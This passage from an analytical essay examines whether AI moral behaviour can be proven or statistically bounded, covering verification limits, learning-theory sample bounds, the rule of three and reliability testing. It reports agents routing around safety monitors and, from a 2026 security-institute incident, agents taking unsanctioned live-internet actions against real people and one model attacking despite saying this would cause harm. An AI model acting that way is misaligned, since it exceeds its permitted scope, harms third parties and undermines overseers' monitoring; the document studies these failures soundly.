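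The proof does not show that x₁ detects pedestrians. If the camera software gives a woman walking a bicycle a signal of only 0.3 and the journey is as urgent as possible, h is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the car drives on. A detection failure of this kind killed Elaine Herzberg. The proof remains valid in such a case because it covers only signals of 0.8 and above.

Designers could try to close the gap by extending the proof back to the camera image. They would then need a specification of which possible images show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why designers use a learned network for the task. They usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture do not change how the network classifies it.

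Interval arithmetic can also fail to prove something true. Suppose two units of a network both compute max(0, x₂), and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. To prove that the output is 0, a verifier must track how the units are related. In a larger network, it may have to check separate cases for whether each unit is zero or positive, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these cases.

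Better methods can usually avoid most of these combinations, but probably not always. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks built from such units is NP-complete. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Katz and colleagues applied their own verifier to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Verifiers have since handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly to check claims about small changes to single pictures. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a rule such as "never help anyone commit a serious crime" is a different kind of claim from one about small changes to an input.

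### What the impossibility results rule out

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a dilemma that no program can always resolve, even with unlimited time. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot guard has the complete source code. If any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, the robot should keep the engineer in custody. Otherwise it should release her. The code always determines which choice is right.

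The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program A always answered this correctly. Somebody could then write a program A′ that takes any program B and uses A to check whether B stops when given its own code as input. If A outputs yes, A′ loops forever, and if A outputs no, A′ stops. If A′ stops when run on its own code, A must have output no, which was wrong. If A′ loops forever, A must have output yes, which was also wrong. So no such program A exists.

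For any program B and input y, the railway's switch software could be written to receive a signal, run B on y for as many steps as the signal has characters, and send the train towards the workers if and only if B stops within those steps. Some signal then endangers the workers exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Requiring the software to be fast doesn't help, because this software always finishes quickly.

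The theorem applies to a robot that must judge every possible program correctly. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases might be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. But a person who checks code by a fixed method is carrying out an algorithm, so the theorem applies to that method whether a person or a robot follows it.

The robot could also follow a stricter policy and release the engineer only if she supplies a proof that her software is harmless. It could check the proof mechanically, even if no mechanical method could find one. The robot would detain some innocent engineers who could not produce a proof, but it would not release a guilty one if the specification was right. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule for real machines, requiring the producer to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer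 can check. They also worry that a government might excuse the crimes of its autonomous weapons as mathematically unavoidable. The theorem does not support that excuse, because the government could have refused to deploy any weapon that lacked a proof.

Other results concern problems that a machine could solve in principle but not in any reasonable time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of choosing the best salad from a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, so finding the best salad may require judging every combination. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 salads, or about 1.07 billion, and judging them all at one per second would take 34 years. A city choosing among 30 epidemic measures that affect one another would face the same number of combinations.

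Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is a serious problem for a utilitarian machine that must find the best action. He also finds intractable problems in rule-based ethics, but a short list of concrete prohibitions can avoid them. A program can check whether a proposed treatment includes a forbidden drug without comparing that treatment with every other one. Stenseke also takes seriously the possibility that human thought is subject to the same limits. If it is, people can't be perfect in this sense either. That gives some support to Shaw and colleagues' refusal to demand perfection from machines.

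Two papers from 2026 apply results of this kind to AI alignment. Großmann reports that Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no truly general system can be persistently certified as safe.

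Both depend on the system or the property being arbitrary. Gumbau Mezquita starts from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to apply the brakes never accelerates the car. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may be far too long to carry out.

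He answers that a general system modifies itself, so a certificate for today's version is not enough. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a certain kind of modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. From this he infers that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be, unless the system has stopped changing.

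The inference fails. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers every request, and the modification replaces any program with one that never answers. This meets all the conditions of his theorem, yet we know without any computation that the next version will be unsafe. A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe, for example by alternating forever between two programs that its designers have verified. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such a system is not general, but then his conclusion would follow from his definition of generality and not from the theorem. The paper is a preprint, and this step is central to its claim about self-modifying systems.

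If a system may rewrite itself in any way, no general method will certify all of its possible successors. Designers can respond by restricting which rewrites they allow, such as only those that come with a proof. That rule will exclude some harmless improvements because they lack a proof. Großmann doubts that general guarantees are available, but accepts that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

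### From a proof about a program to a proof about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a research programme for obtaining such guarantees for powerful systems. Stuart Russell, an early advocate of provably beneficial systems, was a co-author. In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. For the car in the example, the world model would have to include the camera, the road and the people crossing it. The proof would therefore have to cover the link between x₁ and an actual pedestrian, which the designers could previously leave out.

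The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for most of what general-purpose AI systems do. It may be feasible to model a railway junction, but a model for an assistant that talks to the public would have to predict what people do with its answers. Großmann argues that a guarantee about consequences depends on facts that may be unknown or may not exist yet, and concludes that verifying a property of a model cannot settle AI safety once and for all. Drechsler and Plump, who favour formal methods, agree that the proof does not cover errors in the world model.

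A defender can answer that the proof at least puts its assumptions in writing, so engineers can watch for violations. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns a verification's assumptions into a monitor, which detects when a robot's surroundings no longer satisfy them. The robot can then react, for instance by stopping. This helps more with assumptions about things that sensors can measure, like distances, than with the assumption that an email will not mislead its reader.

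Proof that an agent built on a language model obeys written rules was still far off in 2026. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in these agents, and concluded that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task. The most mature technique is runtime monitoring, which blocks unsafe actions as the agent attempts them. It cut unsafe actions by about 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

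Blocking individual unsafe actions may not make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues studied agents that carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The researchers call the lost performance the "verifier tax".

These numbers are provisional. Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of the evidence on a standard scale and gave the lowest rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The verifier tax finding comes from a single study. The paper was also a rapid review. Its database searches took ten days, and one person did the original screening, though three authors later screened a repeated search and largely agreed.

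Dantas and colleagues identify the specification as the bottleneck, because people state their requirements in ordinary language and a verifier needs them in a formal one. When language models translated descriptions from one benchmark into a formal language for planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the others were grammatical, so a verifier would have accepted them even though their meaning was wrong.

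Suppose a company requires that an agent log in before it reads customer data. A faulty translation of this rule might require only that an agent that reads the data also log in at some point. An agent that reads the data first and logs in afterwards would satisfy the translated rule. The verifier would then certify the agent's plan with a valid proof, even though the plan breaks the company's rule.

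## How many examples are enough, according to learning theory

Designers who can't write a rule down precisely can often still label examples of it. With labels in place of a specification, they can get a statistical bound on the error rate rather than a deductive proof. The fourth premise of the Waterloo argument relies on such a bound, and the mathematics behind it dates back to a 1984 theory of learning.

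### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. He gave the example of an urn holding a very large number of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if there are only S types, Valiant proved that 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough to get, with a probability above 99%, a sample that includes the types of at least 99% of the marbles. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. This number is enough no matter how common each type is.

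This result allows the sample to miss the types of a few marbles, and it allows a small chance that the sample misses more than a few. Learning theorists now call learning with both allowances "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. "Approximately" refers to the error rate ε that the designers tolerate. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the error rate exceeds ε. Neither ε nor δ can generally be zero, because a random sample could consist of the same case repeated.

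### Deriving the number of examples

Shaw and colleagues take their formula from the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), which derives it in a few lines. Suppose a program for managing epidemics has 20 parameters with 100 possible settings each. Every combination of settings is a candidate decision function, so the set of candidates, H, has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ members. The designers want an error rate of at most 1% and accept a 5% chance of an unlucky sample.

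A candidate is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad candidate gets one randomly drawn example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 1% and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.00004.

Any particular bad candidate is therefore unlikely to survive 1,000 examples, but there could be almost 10⁴⁰ of them. The chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring it to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

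m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad candidate gets at least one of them wrong. When that happens, a learner that returns any candidate fitting all the examples will return a good one.

For the epidemic program, ln|H| is 92.1 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so about 9,500 examples are enough. Even 10⁴⁰ candidates are manageable because the formula contains only the logarithm of their number. The chance of an unlucky sample, δ, also enters through a logarithm, so reducing it from 5% to one in a million takes only about 1,100 more examples. Reducing the error rate to one in a million, however, takes about 95 million examples, 56 times as many as the annotations that Delphi learned from.

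Large networks have far more candidates. A billion 16-bit parameters can take 2^(16 billion) combinations of values, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. Even an error rate of 1% then requires about 1.1 trillion examples, or roughly 140 moral judgements from every person alive.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody can guarantee anything better without knowing more about the candidates.

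### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

The derivation assumes that the right decision function is among the candidates, that the learner fits every example, that the examples are independent draws from the situations the system will meet in use, and that the labels are right.

Suppose that the right function is not among the candidates, and that the best candidate errs in 4% of cases. The learner can then only hope to come close to 4%. To get within ε of the best candidate, *Understanding Machine Learning* gives

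m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

The epidemic program now needs 1.9 million examples instead of 9,500, and the guaranteed error rate is 5% instead of 1%. Getting an error rate within one in a million of the best candidate's would take about 190 trillion examples. The number of examples needed grows with the square of 1/ε because a single mistake no longer rules a candidate out. The learner has to distinguish a candidate that errs in 4% of cases from one that errs in 5%, and both will make mistakes on the sample.

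If the learner finds a candidate that fits every example, the original bound holds even when the right function is missing from H. The derivation depends only on how likely a bad candidate is to fit every example, not on where the labels came from. The designers can therefore check whether the learner found such a candidate, without having to know in advance that H contains the right function.

The learner may not find a candidate that fits every example, though. If its best candidate is wrong on 2% of the 9,500 examples, the guaranteed upper limit on its error rate is 2% plus √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2m)), or about 9% in total. Even when a candidate that fits does exist, finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation, which Stenseke points out the formula ignores. Valiant's reason to expect such cases was that a good encryption scheme is easy to compute with the key, but anyone who could learn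 it from examples could break it. Large networks can often fit all their training examples, but they have a larger H, so they need more examples for the same guarantee.

It also matters whether the examples are independent. Suppose the 9,500 examples come from only 95 outbreaks, each described 100 times in slightly different words. The designers then have the equivalent of about 95 independent examples. A function that errs on 1% of outbreaks would have a 38% chance of fitting them all. There is no general formula for the equivalent number of independent examples, because it depends on how the examples are related.

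Shaw and colleagues suggest drawing the examples "uniformly" from all possible contexts. The theorem doesn't require this, and it could make the result misleading. Suppose the designers sample 1,000 diseases equally often and the learned function is wrong about ten of them, an error rate of 1%. If those ten diseases cause 40% of real outbreaks, the program will be wrong in 40% of real cases. The theorem holds for any distribution, provided that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the examples, but conditions often change after a system's release.

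The formula bounds how often the system disagrees with the labels. If the labels are wrong, that is not the same as how often the system acts wrongly, as the "Napalm Girl" case showed.

### No free lunch

Designers might include every possible function to make sure that the right one is among the candidates. With N contexts and two actions, there are 2ᴺ functions. For an error rate of 1%, the formula then gives about 69N examples, while labeling every context once would take only N.

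The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does better on average than any other if every function is equally likely to be the right one. Stenseke gives the example of predicting sun or rain on each of three days, which have eight possible weather histories. Any forecasting method will be right on all three days in one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in another three, and wrong on every day in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, the same as tossing a coin.

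*Understanding Machine Learning* proves a version for a single learner. If the learner sees examples of fewer than half of the contexts, there is some task that another learner could do perfectly. On that task, this learner has at least a one in seven chance of erring at least 12.5% of the time.

Shaw and colleagues use a 1997 version of the no-free-lunch theorem by Wolpert and Macready, in which any two learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. They conclude that designers can guarantee a small error only if they know a suitably narrow family of functions that contains the right one. They also consider the suggestion that neural networks succeed because they implicitly favour the kinds of function that occur in nature. They answer that, for moral actions, such implicit restrictions are "far too vague to make any guarantees".

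This is a large concession because nobody has shown which family of functions contains the morally right one. The guarantee that a machine will learn to act morally therefore depends on something the machine's designers don't know. They could still get a bound if the learner fit every example, but they couldn't promise in advance that it would.

The usual reply to no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. Most of the 2ᴺ functions have no pattern. Unlike any ethical theory, one of them might assign isolation to a disease that kills 2.1% of patients, vaccination to one that kills 2.2%, and isolation again to one that kills 2.3%. Stenseke accepts that we can justify a learning method relative to a model of the problem, without showing that it would work in every possible world.

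The reply refutes the claim that learning morality from examples is hopeless, but it does not restore the guarantee. The formula requires a definite set H, and knowing that moral problems have patterns does not give designers one. Moral verdicts can also depend on a single detail. A treatment that is right for a patient who consented is wrong for an otherwise identical patient who refused. A learner that favours smooth functions, which treat similar cases alike, may wrongly approve the treatment for the patient who refused.

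### Bounds for large networks

Large networks often do well on new cases after training on far fewer than a trillion examples, so counting every combination of their parameters must greatly overstate how many they need. Another measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can split three suitably placed points into any two groups but cannot do this for four points, however they are placed. The VC dimension also works for infinite families of functions, but for modern language models it too usually gives useless bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds on a deep network's error rate often exceed 100%, which researchers call vacuous.

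A better approach is for the designers to give the candidates unequal weights before seeing any examples. Each candidate h gets a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and a share P(h)δ of the total chance of failure. The term ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H| in the formula. If the weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe a candidate, this term is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, for a candidate that takes 1,000 bits. An error rate of 1% would require about 70,000 examples, however many parameters the network has. Bounds of this kind require fewer examples for networks that can be compressed into fewer bits.

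In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy published non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Lotfi and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), the 2024 work concerns pre-training and bounds the model's prediction loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that comes next. A low loss on a transcript of a fraud shows that the model predicts the fraudster's words well, but doesn't show that it would refuse to take part.

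Bounds on prediction loss can also be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* computes its bound by counting roughly 10,000 internal features of a model instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token (a word or part of a word). The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and the bound was 14.84. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 165 equally likely tokens, but the bound guaranteed only that it was no worse than choosing among 29,000. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

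Another way to reduce the number of candidates is to keep the network fixed and learn only the prompt, the instructions given to it. There are 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the simple formula gives about 22,000 examples for an error rate of 1%. With only 100 examples, the bound is 219%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the prompts more informative weights, which can tighten the bound if they capture the structure of the data.

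Zhu and colleagues come closer to bounding what a model does. They study models rewarded for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. They train one model in the ordinary way, then train a second to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, which they round off. On average, the second model's update is 14,796 times more compressible than the first's, and the second model keeps 84–97% of the first's performance. The bound depends only on the compressed update, so they can use as elaborate a search as they like to find it.

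If the model answers each training problem many times, its accuracy on new problems is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least its measured accuracy minus approximately

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. With 10,000 problems and 95% confidence, an update of 100 bits costs about 6 percentage points. An update of a million bits costs 589, so the bound is vacuous.

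Zhu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' actual accuracy and exceeded the original models' accuracy by 9–51%. This is an advance for models with billions of parameters. But a gap of 6% would allow six wrong answers in every hundred even if the model solved every training problem. The original model must also not have learned from the same problems, because the designers have to fix the weights P(h) before seeing the examples.

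In principle, the same theorem could bound wrong conduct. The reward can be any score within fixed limits, so designers could give 1 for a permissible action and 0 for a wrong one. But they would need a procedure that judges every action correctly. A program can do this for sums, but nobody has such a procedure for morality in general. Zhu and colleagues also exclude environments that change over time, such as live online tools, so the theorem doesn't cover many of the agents whose conduct people most want to bound.

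### Where the errors fall

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define a function's error as the probability that it is wrong on a randomly drawn case. This is an average, so it does not show who bears the errors. Suppose 1% of patients have a disability that changes which treatment is right. A program that is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else has an error rate of 1%, which is within the bound.

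If a group makes up a share g of all cases, an overall error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/g within that group. With ε = 1%, the group's error rate could be as high as 2% if it makes up half of all cases, 20% if it makes up one in twenty, and 100% if it makes up one in a hundred. Errors will probably concentrate in small groups more than chance alone would suggest, because small groups supply few examples. Similarly, the types that a sample from Valiant's urn misses are usually the rare ones.

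Designers who know which groups matter can correct this by drawing a separate sample from each group and looking for one candidate that fits all the samples. For ten groups, the epidemic program would need about 9,700 examples from each, or 97,000 in total, to bound the error rate at 1% in every group with 95% confidence. The bound would not cover any group the designers failed to list.

Rare but grave cases are harder to sample. If a kind of case occurs once in a million, there is less than a 1% chance that 9,500 examples will include one. More generally, Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that a system needs more than about 1/p examples to learn from a disaster with probability p. Yao goes too far in treating this as one of five proofs that machine learning cannot produce safe AI. Although the bound gives no assurance that a system will avoid a disaster that none of its examples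 contained, the system can still do so, just as a driver who has never seen a child chase a ball into the road will still brake.

Designers could also give grave errors more weight, for example by counting each as 1,000 ordinary ones. Suppose they want the weighted total to average no more than 0.01 ordinary errors per case. An error rate of one in 100,000 meets that limit even if every error is grave. If the learner fits every example, the epidemic program needs about 9.5 million examples to reach that rate. If no candidate fits every example, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the weight. Getting within 0.01 of the best candidate's weighted average would then take 1.9 trillion examples, compared with 1.9 million without the weighting.

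## What a test record shows about the rate of wrong actions

The bounds on training need so many examples because the learner chooses its decision function after seeing them, and among 10⁴⁰ candidates a bad one may fit by luck. Someone who receives the finished epidemic program and tries it on new cases has only one candidate to worry about. In the formula for training examples, |H| becomes 1 and its logarithm becomes 0, which leaves

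m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the test needs about 300 cases instead of 9,500. The tester does not need to know how many parameters the program has, which examples its designers used, or whether it learned from examples. The calculation is the same for a language model, a set of handwritten rules and a surgeon.

### A record without a wrong action

Suppose a system acts wrongly with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. It then gets through n cases without a wrong action with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen such a clean record can rule out every p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

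(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a wrong action, the tester can claim a rate below 1%, and after 3,000, a rate below 0.1%. The tester needs about 3 million such cases to claim a rate below one in a million.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can exclude a rate above 3%, but a rate of 2% would still produce such a record 13% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug regulation, for side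 effects that nobody in a trial had. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of 3,000 error-free cases concerned patients with a certain disability, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6% for those patients, compared with 0.1% for all cases.

The limit is the worst error rate that the record leaves plausible, and it can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it this way to be conservative may backfire. Suppose a hospital's present procedure errs in 0.8% of cases and a new program has handled 300 cases without error. The limit for the program is 1%, and if the hospital treats that as the program's actual error rate, it will keep the old procedure. A statistician who began by considering every error rate equally likely would expect the program to err in 1 of 302 cases, or 0.33%, and would switch.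 Another standard starting assumption gives about half that rate. The paper recommends starting from what people already know about the system. That is sensible for a drug that resembles older drugs, but people disagree about the starting point for a new kind of AI system, and the rule of three at least does not depend on it.

### A record with failures

A tester who sees a wrong action can continue the test, but needs more cases to support the same claim. The upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n with one wrong action in n cases, and about 6.3/n with two. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester therefore needs 4.7 million cases in total if one action was wrong, compared with 3 million if none were.

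When failures are more common, testers usually report a range. If the true rate is p, the observed share p̂ will typically differ from it by a few multiples of √(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's method keeps every p for which the difference is at most z = 1.96 multiples, which gives roughly 95% confidence. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtained a record of this kind in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The observed rate was 8.2%, and Wilson's formula gives a range from 4.5% to 14.4%.

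That range accounts only for chance, and the runs were far from a random sample of ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber misuse filters, which are normally active in the public versions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve without exceeding its scope. These conditions probably raised the rate, but nobody knows by how much, and AISI declines to say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

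Pooling the models also hides a large difference between them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. Wilson's ranges are 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, which by the rule of three excludes only an average rate above about 7% across the five.

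Even these ranges are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the unsanctioned actions were part of a single line of activity, so the nine Mythos 5 runs provide less evidence than nine independent runs would.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up with simulated versions of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A test that recorded only its answers would have counted those cases as successes.

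The 122 runs are therefore weak evidence of how often these systems act wrongly in ordinary use. No number of successful runs could prove that the systems never act wrongly, but one failure is enough to disprove it, and these runs include at least one.

### What scale does to a small rate

An error rate of one in a million would be remarkable in a person. Someone who faced one morally serious decision a day for 60 years would have about a 98% chance of never acting wrongly. But a single AI system makes decisions for many people. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, and each has one morally serious exchange with it a week. At that error rate, it would act wrongly about 1,200 times a week, or about 62,000 times a year.

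To bring the expected number of wrong actions down to one a week, the rate would have to be one in 1.2 billion. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 3.6 billion cases without a wrong action, which is everything the assistant does in such exchanges over three weeks. A developer could realistically collect that many only by releasing the system first.

Ordinary evaluations are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use answer billions a day. A system that never acts wrongly on 1,000 test queries could still have a wrong-action rate of 0.3%, which in the example would mean 3.6 million wrong actions a week.

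### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs such as those that control aircraft. If such a program may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be at least about 10 billion hours. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of more than a million years to see the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

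Testing can take impractically long even if testers repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one set of data that Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

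Developers can also have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing directly for shared failures takes as long as testing the whole system, so voting does not reduce the testing needed. Developers who have one AI model check another face the same difficulty, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

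Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely make decisions but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A language model fits this exception better than a flight computer, because developers can put invented dilemmas to thousands of copies at once. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also find out whether each answer was right. Human judges who spent five minutes on each case would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to judge 3 million cases.

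Automated judges are faster, but they miss some wrong actions. If a judge detects only half of them, a record of n clean cases limits only the rate of detectable wrong actions, and the upper limit on the true rate doubles to 6/n. Three million clean cases would then support a claim that the true rate is at most two in a million.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he thinks doing so will probably not be practical in every case.

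Cars have a much less demanding target. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used what amounts to the rule of three to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

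This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths at all. To estimate a rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the testers would need to observe 96 deaths, which takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is harder still. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars, the distance needed is

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]².

The 1.645 gives 95% confidence that a claimed improvement is real, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For cars that are 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles. For cars that are 5% safer, it is 215 billion, because the formula squares the difference between the rates. Injuries are more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the reported human rate.

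Ten years later, Waymo had almost reached 275 million miles, the lowest of the figures for deaths. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, on the French technology site Clubic, reports that its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that Waymo still lacks the miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human rate includes deaths whoever was at fault, so a comparable count would probably include this one, and with one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo gathered its miles by running a taxi service, which supports Kalra and Paddock's view that nobody can obtain this evidence by test-driving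 before release.

### Releasing a system only if it passes

A developer can also make a good test unreliable by repeating it. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a program, each of which errs in 1% of cases. It tests each version on 299 new cases and releases one that makes no mistakes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company could then claim with 95% confidence that the released version's error rate is below 1%, which would be false. It could correct for the number of attempts by testing each version on about 600 cases.

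*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) describes a learning algorithm that tests its result on held-out data before returning it. The user defines a harm that can be measured from data, then sets a limit on it and a confidence level. The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses the first part to choose a candidate solution, with no restriction on how many it tries, and tests only that one on the second part. If the upper confidence bound on the harm is within the user's limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

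With a limit of 1%, a confidence of 95% and 1,000 cases in the second part, a candidate passes if it acts wrongly no more than four times. A candidate that acts wrongly five times fails, although its measured rate is only 0.5%. With fewer than 299 cases, even a candidate that never acts wrongly can't pass. Thomas and colleagues tried their algorithms on predicting students' grades and on setting insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. In the grades task, the harm was a difference between the average errors for men and women.

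The method's advantage is that it can return "no solution", whereas an ordinary learning algorithm always returns something. A claim still needs just as many cases. The guarantee lapses if the designers get "no solution" and try again with the same second part, and it covers only the harm that the user managed to define.

### Adjusting how often a system defers

Conformal risk control suits systems whose caution the designers can adjust. Suppose the hospital's program refers a case to a doctor when its doubt exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to more referrals and fewer wrong actions. The designers have 999 labelled cases and want the chance of a wrong action to be at most 1%. They choose the highest threshold at which the program acts wrongly in at most nine of those cases.

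They stop at nine because the next patient's case counts as a possible tenth failure, and 10 out of 1,000 is 1%. If that case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the program acts wrongly on it is at most 1%. In general, with n cases, an average loss of R at the chosen setting, a largest possible loss of B and a tolerance of α, the designers need

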